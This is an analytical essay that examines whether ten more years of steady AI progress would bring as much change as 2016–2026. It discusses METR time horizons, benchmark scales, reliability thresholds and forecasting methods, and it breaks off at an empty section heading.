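# Would Ten More Years of Steady AI Progress Change as Much as the Last Ten? The Claim and the Methods of Long-Range AI Forecasting

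## The claim, and what the last ten years of AI brought

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. In 2016 the AI that most people knew they were using was a voice assistant on a phone, which could set a timer or read out the weather. In late 2026 it is a chatbot that can explain a tax form and argue about the answer, or an agent that can write and test a complex program on its own. Much of the debate about what comes next is about whether progress will accelerate, and above all whether AI will speed up its own development. Some people think that debate can wait, because even if AI only keeps improving as steadily as it has, the ten years to 2036 will bring as much change as the ten that produced chatbots.

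I'll call this the steady-progress claim. It sounds modest because it doesn't assume a breakthrough or a runaway machine. Whether it is modest depends on what "steadily" and "change" mean, and on how much the last ten years brought.

### Some vocabulary

In AI, a *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A *language model* learns from text, mainly by predicting the next word. Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of five hundred mathematics problems, scored by the share a model solves.

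*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Henshall (2023) gives figures for an early and a recent system in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. The Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 machine that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, needed about 700,000 operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needed an estimated 21 septillion, or 21 followed by 24 zeros.

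Progress is *linear* when a quantity grows by the same amount in each equal period, and *exponential* when it grows by the same percentage. If a measure of AI stands at 10 today and gains 10 points a year, it reaches 110 after a decade. If it doubles every year instead, it reaches 10,240. One real measure that has grown exponentially is the length of task an AI model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need for it. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ten years at that pace would mean about seventeen doublings, making the tasks more than 100,000 times as long.

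### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the steady-progress claim looks like this:

1. AI changed a great deal over the last ten years.
2. Over the next ten years AI will progress at the same rate.
3. Equal amounts of progress bring equal amounts of change.
4. Therefore the next ten years will bring as much change as the last ten did.

The word "change" in the claim can refer to capability or impact. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *Impact* is the difference AI makes to work, the economy and daily life once people use it. A model that could do all of a bookkeeper's work would be a large change in capability, but it would have no impact until firms started using it. The claim could therefore mean that the systems of 2036 will be as far beyond those of 2026 as those of 2026 are beyond Siri, or that ordinary life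 will change as much by 2036 as it has since 2016.

Premise 3 must be much stronger to support the second conclusion, about impact, than the first, about capability. If C is a score for capability, linear progress means that C(2036) − C(2026) equals C(2026) − C(2016). The capability conclusion follows, provided that a point on the scale of C stands for the same amount of ability everywhere along it. The impact conclusion also requires people and organisations to adopt each new gain in capability about as fast and as thoroughly as the last, which linear progress does not guarantee. They might adopt it more slowly, because the easy uses went first, or much faster, if AI passes some threshold of reliability that lets it replace people instead of assisting them.

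People doubt premise 2 from both sides. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems and was about to join the AI company Anthropic, argued for very wide margins of error in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). Carlini would not have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they plateaued, becoming only cheaper and somewhat better. Carlini compares the plateau to the American space programme. NASA began in 1958 with 0.1 percent of the federal budget. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and a thoughtful observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon. Then the programme's share of federal spending fell by half within five years and never recovered. The last moonwalk took place in 1972. Carlini thinks language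 models have also advanced largely by brute force, through spending that has to keep increasing.

The opposite doubt about premise 2 is that progress has already sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent METR estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. If that is right, premise 2 is false as stated, but only a slowdown would threaten the conclusion. Someone who holds the steady-progress claim can instead assume "at least the same rate" and conclude "at least as much change".

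### Two versions in print

Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) states the capability conclusion almost word for word. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that gathers data on AI progress, wrote that by default we should expect the difference between the AI of 2025 and the AI of a decade later to be "just as substantial" as the difference between 2016 and 2025.

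The statement is interesting because it comes in an essay against extrapolation. Erdil criticizes the habit of looking at what AI does now and imagining the same thing, only better. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published an influential estimate of which jobs computers might take over, and assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could specify step by step. Deep learning, in which a network with many layers works out its own procedure from examples, made that assumption obsolete within a few years. Economists then described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which fitted the systems of the mid-2010s very well but gave no hint of programs that write essays and draw pictures. Erdil thinks that people who talk about "generative AI" are making the same mistake for a third time.

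Erdil grants that trends are often the better guide for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But they fail for tasks AI cannot do at all, and Erdil thinks most of the future economic gain lies in those tasks.

"Just as substantial" extrapolates the size of the next decade's change from the size of the last one's, which is in some tension with Erdil's warning in the same essay against anchoring even on the present rate of change when forecasting more than a few years ahead. The two can be reconciled if we separate how much will be new from what the new things will be. The past gives a forecaster a reason to expect a lot of novelty but very little help in naming it. But then the forecast is hard to check, because "substantial" isn't defined by any measure. Erdil does not rely on it much, and goes on to a separate argument from the computing power of the human brain. He also doesn't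 believe in linear progress. He predicts abrupt jumps and points out that benchmark scores have not risen in straight lines, so his reasons don't support the steady-progress claim, even though it shares his conclusion.

To find someone who really held that progress is linear, one has to go back to an essay on the website of the International Institute for Analytics, *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*. It has no byline or date, but it is very probably by Thomas Davenport of Babson College, from late 2018 or soon after. The essay refers to surveys from 2018 and calls Martin Ford's interview collection *Architects of Intelligence*, published that year, new. Its author mentions having just written a book on AI. Davenport co-founded the institute and had a new book out, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Enterprise AI* (2019). He also co-wrote the two Deloitte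 surveys of executives on which the essay relies, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2019). He told Babson Magazine (2019) that AI's changes so far were "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and the essay uses the same pair of words.

The essay argues that AI "is certainly getting better, but at a linear rate", and that it will be evolutionary in the short run and revolutionary in the long run. It was written to calm people down. In the 2017 Deloitte survey, 76 percent of executives who knew the technology expected it to transform their companies within three years, but the essay reports "zero evidence" of such rapid change. It notes that the internet typically took a decade or more to transform a company or an industry.

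The essay was a sensible warning to executives in a hurry, but it is a weak argument that AI progress is linear, for two reasons. The first is that most of its evidence concerns AI's impact. According to the essay, AI supports single tasks and not whole jobs, most organisations lack training data, and people with the right skills are scarce. These problems would make companies slow to benefit from AI however fast the technology itself was improving.

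The other reason concerns the essay's main argument about capability, which is that after more than sixty years of research an exponential technology "would have already conquered the world". That does not follow. A quantity that starts at a millionth of some target and doubles every three years needs sixty years to reach the target, and after forty-five years it is only about 3 percent of the way there. An observer in year forty-five would see little progress, even though the target was only fifteen years away.

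The essay also chose an unlucky example. It counted language among the harder areas because some language systems required a company to invest heavily in building a "knowledge graph", a hand-organised map of facts and how they connect. Early language models that didn't need a knowledge graph already existed, and ChatGPT, which is built on a later one, came out within about four years.

*AI Use Cases*, a personal blog essay from about 2023, makes a similar claim over a shorter span. It looks back to 2017 and says that "if the next six years are anything like the past six have been", the world of 2030 will be very different. The essay draws this conclusion about impact from a record that consists mainly of advances in capability.

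### From scripted assistants to agents

In the best-known achievement of AI research in 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* lists that victory alongside Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa, the consumer products of the time.

These assistants could talk only in a limited way. One program turned the user's speech into text, and another matched the text to a list of requests that engineers had anticipated. A script then supplied the action or the reply. If a request was not on the list, the assistant returned a web search or an apology. The text bots that companies put on messaging services that year worked in much the same way, often with buttons so that users would not type something unexpected. Most other AI ran in the background, in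 film recommendations and bank fraud alerts. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, told Lynch (2017) that AI was "still extremely limited" compared with human intelligence.

Ng also drew up a table for the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 showing what AI could and could not do. Erdil reprints it to show that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that people first associated with AI by 2025.

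Erdil calls all of these new capabilities, which is slightly too strong. Computers could already answer some questions well in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Ng's table, published in a business magazine, listed what he thought managers should know about, so it was not a full list of what laboratories could do. Still, Ng was about as well placed as anyone to see what was coming. The following year, in the talk *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he offered the rule of thumb that AI could now or soon automate anything a typical person does "with less than a second of thinking". That rule did not cover writing a working program, which takes longer.

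In the same year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly every chatbot since. Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer takes in a whole stretch of text at once and calculates, for each word, how much weight to give the others. Chips can do these calculations in parallel, so developers could train much larger models on much more text.

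OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. It could barely "fumble its way through a coherent paragraph", as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* puts it. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with the same basic design at more than a hundred times the size. It could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 had only hinted at. A user could type three English sentences with their French translations, add a fourth in English, and get its translation back, although nobody had trained the model specifically to translate.

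Carlini, an AI specialist, reviewed his own talks from roughly 2018 to 2021 and found them "clearly and obviously wrong". He had thought of language models as "fun toys to play around with", perhaps useful for a narrow job like translation, and he still thought so after GPT-2, GPT-3, and PaLM, a Google model that could explain jokes. In about 2021, it seemed plain to him that a system trained only to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs or form any internal picture of the world. In 2025, when he was already using the models in his daily work, he wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind."

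Carlini worked on these models, and he still misjudged them while the change was under way. One man's change of mind does not measure progress, but his case supports the first premise, and it is a reason to doubt firm views about what AI will be unable to do in 2036.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its model was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on examples and ratings from people, so that it would answer a question rather than just continue the text. It was the first language model most of the public encountered. It could still do little unaided. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* puts the time horizon of ChatGPT's original model at 36 seconds.

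By the autumn of 2024 many people were saying that language models had stopped improving. That September OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained another, r1. It took an existing model, gave it many hard problems, and adjusted it to do more of what led to right answers and less of what led to wrong ones. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, so the largest gains came in mathematics and programming.

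In 2025 developers used reasoning models as agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the computer executes it, and the model reads the result and chooses the next step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released early that year, could write complex programs in one go. By the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to CivAI.

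In 2016, the rule of thumb was that AI could automate tasks that take a person about one second of thought. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) brought METR's measurements of public models up to November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what the two models, which are versions of one system, did in testing before their November release. They came up with original designs for three electronic devices that worked, answered two unsolved questions about black holes, and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into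 a form that a computer can check.

So the first premise looks safe for capability, though the change has been uneven. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. People who judge progress by benchmarks will therefore disagree with people who judge it by office work about how much the last decade brought, and so about what "as much again" means.

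What the claim means also depends on when someone makes it. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, most people would have taken "another ten years like the last ten" to mean better voice assistants and perhaps an AI victory over a human champion at another game. In December 2026, it means as much change again as there was between Siri and a model that designs working electronic devices. If AI progress had been linear all along, on a scale that matched what people mean by change, the choice of decade would have made no difference.

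## What "linear" means, and whether the conclusion follows

If a quantity grows from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 over three years, it curves sharply upwards on an ordinary graph. On a graph with a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by ten instead of adding a fixed amount, the same four points lie on a straight line. One person could say that progress has exploded and another that it has been steady, and neither would be wrong. Calling progress "linear" therefore doesn't tell you much until you know the scale.

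The steady-progress claim names no scale, and the choice makes an enormous difference.

### Three straight lines to 2036

METR's time horizons are a convenient example. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026. METR used different tasks for the two figures, so they aren't strictly comparable, and the calculations below are only illustrative.

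Suppose the next ten years add as many hours as the last ten did. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), so nearly all of the 27 hours came within the decade. Another 27 hours would bring the horizon to 54 hours in late 2036, which is a single doubling. Kinniment and colleagues report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach 54 hours by March 2027.

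Using the recent rate may seem fairer. The horizon grew by 26 hours in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, or 1.3 hours a month. Ten more years at that rate would add 156 hours and bring the total to 183 hours, a little over a month of full-time work.

"Steady" could also mean that the doubling time stays constant. At the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) found over the long run, ten years would turn 27 hours into 27 × 2^(120/7), or about 4 million hours, which is roughly 2,000 years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year.

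| What stays constant until late 2036 | Horizon in late 2036 | When a 3.6-month doubling time would get there |
|---|---|---|
| Hours gained per decade, as in 2016–2026 | 54 hours | In under 4 months |
| Hours gained per month, as since March 2025 | 183 hours | In about 10 months |
| A doubling time of seven months | About 4 million hours | In about 5 years |

The argument fails if the answer is 54 hours. Measured in hours, the two decades contain equal progress, but hardly anyone would say that going from 27 hours to 54 changes as much as going from a phone that sets a timer to a model that can do three days' programming. The same problem arises for anything that grows exponentially. If a quantity H has always doubled every d months, then H(t + d) − H(t) = H(t), so in each doubling time it gains as much as it gained in all the time before. Matching the last ten years' gain therefore takes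 at most one more doubling, and someone who expects that to take another ten years is forecasting that AI progress will nearly stop.

The 183-hour answer is stranger because it implies both a speed-up and a slowdown. The next decade would add almost six times as many hours to the horizon as the last one did, but the horizon would double fewer than three times, after doubling almost five times in the previous twenty months. A model with an even chance of finishing a month-long project could still matter a great deal to employers. The claim might then come true because month-long projects are valuable, but their value doesn't follow from the premise that progress is linear.

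At 4 million hours, the claim looks far too weak, but the assumption behind it is no longer modest, since "steady" progress now means a roughly 145,000-fold increase in the horizon. The figure is also hard to interpret, because it equals about 2,000 years of work for one person. As of March 2026, METR (2026) had no task longer than 30 hours to test models on. METR also described its horizons as often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, but that matters much less here than the choice of scale. Halving or doubling the 27-hour horizon changes the result to 2 million or 8 million hours, while assuming steady growth in hours instead of steady doubling changes it to 54 hours.

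### No agreed ruler

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, Effective Altruism Forum, August 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI provides the right scale. The essay relies on an old distinction between three kinds of scale.

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the second runner beat the third by a second or by an hour. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called a multiple of another. A temperature of 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is not a true zero.

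If we know only the order of the models, we can rescale their scores in any way that preserves it. For example, if three models score 1, 2 and 3, cubing the scores gives 1, 8 and 27. The order is the same, but the gaps, which were equal, are now 7 and 19. The steady-progress claim compares two gaps, 2016 to 2026 and 2026 to 2036, so it needs at least an interval scale. Saying that AI has become "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale.

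Benchmark scores have neither a meaningful zero nor equal steps. A pupil who gets six sums right out of ten isn't one and a half times as good at mathematics as a pupil who gets four. How much ability an extra point represents depends on which questions the designers included. If they wrote many problems of middling difficulty and few hard ones, a model improving at a constant rate would gain forty points quickly and then seem to stall.

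Elo ratings, which come from chess, are better in this respect because equal gaps mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them, whether both are beginners or both are grandmasters. Researchers can rate AI models in the same way, for example by asking users which of two answers they prefer. But the ratings measure the chance of winning, which depends on how small a difference the contest can detect. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, with Alice 10 percent more productive. An employer who can detect a 1 percent difference will almost always choose Alice, while one who can detect only a 50 percent difference will choose almost at random. Alice's rating would be far above Bob's with the first employer and close to his with the second, even though the applicants are the same.

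The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, looks more like a real interval scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. When α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model one unit better scores 73 percent, and a model two units better scores 88 percent. The method therefore treats the step from 50 to 73 as the same amount of progress as the step from 73 to 88. Nobody discovered that these steps are equal. Ho and colleagues chose the curve, and the curve makes them equal. They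 also tried a straight line cut off at both ends, and as Lewis points out, it fitted the data about as well.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve is a fairly small problem, because other reasonable curves would not change the broad trend. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If each new generation of benchmarks separated similar models more sharply, scores would accelerate even if AI were improving at a constant rate. The statistics can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do, and suggests that this may explain some of the ECI's acceleration that year, but calls the analysis far from conclusive.

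Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rose perhaps twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. They suggested that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that jump feel smaller, or that their data on the older models was too limited. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the gaps come from the modelling assumptions and needn't match anything else. This should worry anyone who holds the steady-progress claim. If people can't agree which of two past jumps was larger, with all three models available to test, it is hard to see how they could agree that a future jump will equal a past one.

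That leaves time horizons, which have a true zero and familiar units. Hours are a real scale for task length, but not necessarily for ability. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis treats this as absurd, and I think most people would agree.

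Lewis suggests that the exponential may have more to do with people than with AI. As a problem gets harder in equal steps, the time a person needs may multiply with each step. Someone who knows the times tables can answer 7 × 8 at once, but might need weeks of study to answer one question from a doctoral exam. A model that improved by equal steps of difficulty would then show an exponentially growing horizon. Task length would also depend on who did the task. METR found that its own engineers did some jobs on its code about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired.

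### One trend, two pictures

The ECI rises in something close to a straight line, while time horizons in hours curve sharply upward. According to Lewis, the two graphs show much the same thing with different vertical axes. For each additional 6 percent of METR's tasks that a model solves, its time horizon roughly doubles.

Ho and colleagues give a formula for getting from one picture to the other:

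time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The fit is good but not perfect (R² = 0.85). The best models gained an estimated 0.55 units of C a year. By the formula, adding 0.55 to C multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so steady growth in C means exponential growth in the horizon. If C kept rising at that rate for ten years, it would gain 5.5 units and the horizon would become about 650 million times longer.

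The same conversion applies to claims that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expresses METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic in terms of the ECI. "Twofold" makes sense only if a point on the ECI means the same amount everywhere on the scale. In the units of Ho and colleagues, doubling the rate from 0.55 to 1.1 a year would raise the yearly growth in the horizon from 7.6-fold to about 58-fold, so whether progress is "twice as fast" again depends on the axis.

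The logarithm of the time horizon may not be the scale we want, even though it is nearly a straight line over time and agrees fairly well with the ECI. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship between task length and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Elsewhere the relationship was close to METR's assumption. So moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

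This weakens the case for the logarithmic scale but doesn't defeat it. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's underlying ability directly, the results lined up almost exactly with METR's original horizons on a logarithmic axis. For software tasks of up to about a day, each doubling therefore seems to represent a roughly equal gain in the ability to pass the tests. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern should hold for longer tasks, and a forecast for 2036 is about much longer ones.

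The replies to Lewis's essay were mostly friendly. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees. Another took a view close to Lewis's own, that straight-line progress on an Elo-like scale is exponential improvement, so the two graphs must be consistent.

The most interesting reply questioned the comparison with temperature. Thermometers that rely on different physical effects can give scales that agree at two fixed points and nowhere else, and for someone building a quantum computer, removing one degree near absolute zero is far harder than cooling a room from 12°C to 11°C. So physicists also had to choose a scale, which shows that AI researchers don't need to find the one true scale before they measure anything. But physicists could justify their choice because it gave them simple, general laws. AI has few such laws yet, and none that converts test scores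 into "how much the world changes".

Lewis thinks money may be the least bad yardstick because people care about it directly. A commenter agreed that revenue is a nice number to use, but added that if the trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy combined in about three years. So measuring progress in revenue doesn't make it safe to extend the trend.

### Equal progress and equal change

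Even if the scale problem were solved and C were an interval scale of capability, the claim would still need its third premise, that equal amounts of progress bring equal amounts of change. If V(C) is the total change that AI of capability C makes possible, this premise requires V(C + Δ) − V(C) to be the same for every starting value of C, so V must be a straight line. There are good reasons to expect that V is not a straight line.

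Many uses of AI have a threshold. Developers had been working with GPT-3 for about two years when OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chat window. The underlying ability to write and summarise had improved, but by much less than the public's use of AI grew in the following months. Most of the difference came from crossing the threshold between a system that specialists could make useful with effort and one that anybody could talk to.

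Programming may also have crossed a threshold. Lewis reports that a few people say they no longer write code by hand, and points out that METR's horizons stayed on their existing trend through the models and tools that brought this about. Or earlier models may already have been good enough, with products and habits needing time to catch up. Either way, the capability graph did not show how much programmers' work had changed.

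A threshold can appear even when progress is perfectly regular. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it does the whole job correctly with probability p^100.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Each row cuts the error rate tenfold, so a researcher who plots errors on a logarithmic axis sees steady progress. An employer sees a system that is useless, then unreliable, then good, and after that hardly any difference. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, which makes the jump less sharp, but the general pattern should still hold.

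The last row also shows how a large gain in capability can matter little. The best chess programs have not lost to people for years, and games between them from the normal starting position nearly always end in a draw. Tournament organisers have to use lopsided starting positions to find out which program is better. Further improvement makes almost no difference to someone who wants to beat a human or learn from a stronger player.

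The value of a higher success rate depends on the job. An autopilot that works 99 percent of the time is useless, so nearly all of its value comes from the final fraction of a percent, and a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent would be trivial. A system that made a major scientific discovery in one attempt out of a hundred would already be enormously valuable, and the same rise could matter a great deal.

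Naam gives a reason to think that measured gains may be becoming less useful at work. He argues that the gap between horizons estimated from benchmarks and those OpenAI reports for its internal work is widening, because the internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, but if the pattern holds more widely, each doubling of the benchmark horizon corresponds to less than a doubling of the horizon at work.

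I think the best argument for the third premise is that the economy contains many thousands of tasks, each with its own threshold. If these thresholds are spread evenly along the scale of capability, equal steps of progress will cross about equal numbers of them, and V will look roughly linear even though the value of each task jumps at its threshold. But the thresholds may not be evenly spread. Many of them may sit close together, for instance at the point where a model becomes reliable enough to work without a person checking it. A firm might gain little from a model that can do nine tenths of a job and a great deal from one that can do all of it, because only then can the firm leave the job to the model.

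### When the argument is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. One easy way to make the steady-progress argument valid is to measure progress by the change it brings, so that equal progress brings equal change by definition. But then the premise that AI will progress at the same rate means that it will bring as much change over the next ten years as it did over the last ten, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

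A more useful reading measures progress in doublings of the time horizon. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to 27 hours took about fifteen and a half doublings. If the next decade brings as many again, and each doubling changes as much as the one before it, the conclusion about capability follows. To conclude only that there will be *at least* as much change, it is enough to assume that no doubling brings less change than the one before it. The conclusion about impact also requires steady adoption.

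This version makes a substantive claim, but the word "linear" obscures most of it. Another fifteen and a half doublings would take the horizon to about 1.3 million hours, or some 650 years of one person's work. Anyone who accepts that premise is assuming that an exponential trend will continue for another decade, and shouldn't present the premise as the cautious alternative to believing in exponential growth.

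Lewis concedes that people can compare some gaps without a numerical scale. Almost everyone would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, although nobody has a unit of democracy. Similarly, Erdil's "just as substantial" could mean that a well-informed person looking back from 2036 would judge that what AI can do changed as much between 2026 and 2036 as between 2016 and 2026. That forecast is intelligible, but judging past decades in the same way gives no reason to expect equal change, because most people would probably say that AI changed far more between 2016 and 2026 than between 2006 and 2016.

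## What measured capability trends show

People who want to measure how fast AI has improved usually start with METR's graph of time horizons against release dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called the test behind the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the graph was how many people first encountered the idea that AI would be a big deal. METR draws the graph in four steps, and each step affects what a forecaster can infer from it.

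### From a stopwatch to a doubling time

METR first measures how long software tasks take people. The task set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to training a small AI model, and a program marks each result right or wrong. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow engineer. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human time for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

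Next, METR gives an AI model the same instructions, lets it work alone, repeats the run several times and records how often it succeeds. The time the model takes doesn't count, and may be only a few minutes for a five-hour task.

The third step turns these results into a single number. METR assumes that the model's chance of success p falls smoothly as the human time t rises, along an S-shaped *logistic* curve:

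ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how sharply its chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the values that best match the recorded successes and failures. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5. There the left side is zero, so the horizon is h = 2^(α/β).

A hypothetical model with α = 6 and β = 0.75, where t is in minutes, has a horizon of 2⁸, or 256 minutes. On the curve, its chance of success is 68 percent for a task half that long and 32 percent for one twice that long. An employer might care more about the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is only 71 minutes.

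The last figure is less trustworthy than the first because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon. Its new successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks, whether or not the model actually fails more of them.

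Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. The line fits very well, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. METR has limited capacity and doesn't test every model, so *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts results, leaves out some releases.

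### The doubling time gets shorter

In METR's first graph, published in March 2025, the newest models were already somewhat above the seven-month trend line, and METR noted that the doubling time since 2024 might be closer to four months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months. Even small differences in doubling time compound over the years.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
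|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 145,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.1 billion-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 11 billion-fold |

Shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 makes a tenfold difference after a decade. A ten-year extrapolation therefore means little unless the doubling time is known very precisely and stays constant, so the last column should not be read as a forecast.

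Even a forecast for a single year can go wrong quickly. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The seven-month trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up and guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra had dropped the forecast and guessed more than 100 hours by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

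METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to the one that replaced it. The comparison is loose, because Cotra was thinking of tasks like METR's old ones and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder ones. Cotra may have raised the forecast too much, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks of the same length would have been. The published horizons can't distinguish between these explanations.

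METR needed the new tasks because the old set had too few hard ones left. It had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model passes nearly everything, the data barely constrain the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a difference of more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

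The November update added longer tasks with checkable answers, as well as open-ended tasks, similar to the work AI researchers do, that can't be graded automatically. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They do worse on tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have improved on the judgement tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the best models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is a large improvement for one year, but two verbal grades are too little to calculate a rate of progress, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Progress may also be slower here because reinforcement learning, the training method behind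 the reasoning models, requires work that can be graded quickly, and it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is successful.

### How sure is the slope?

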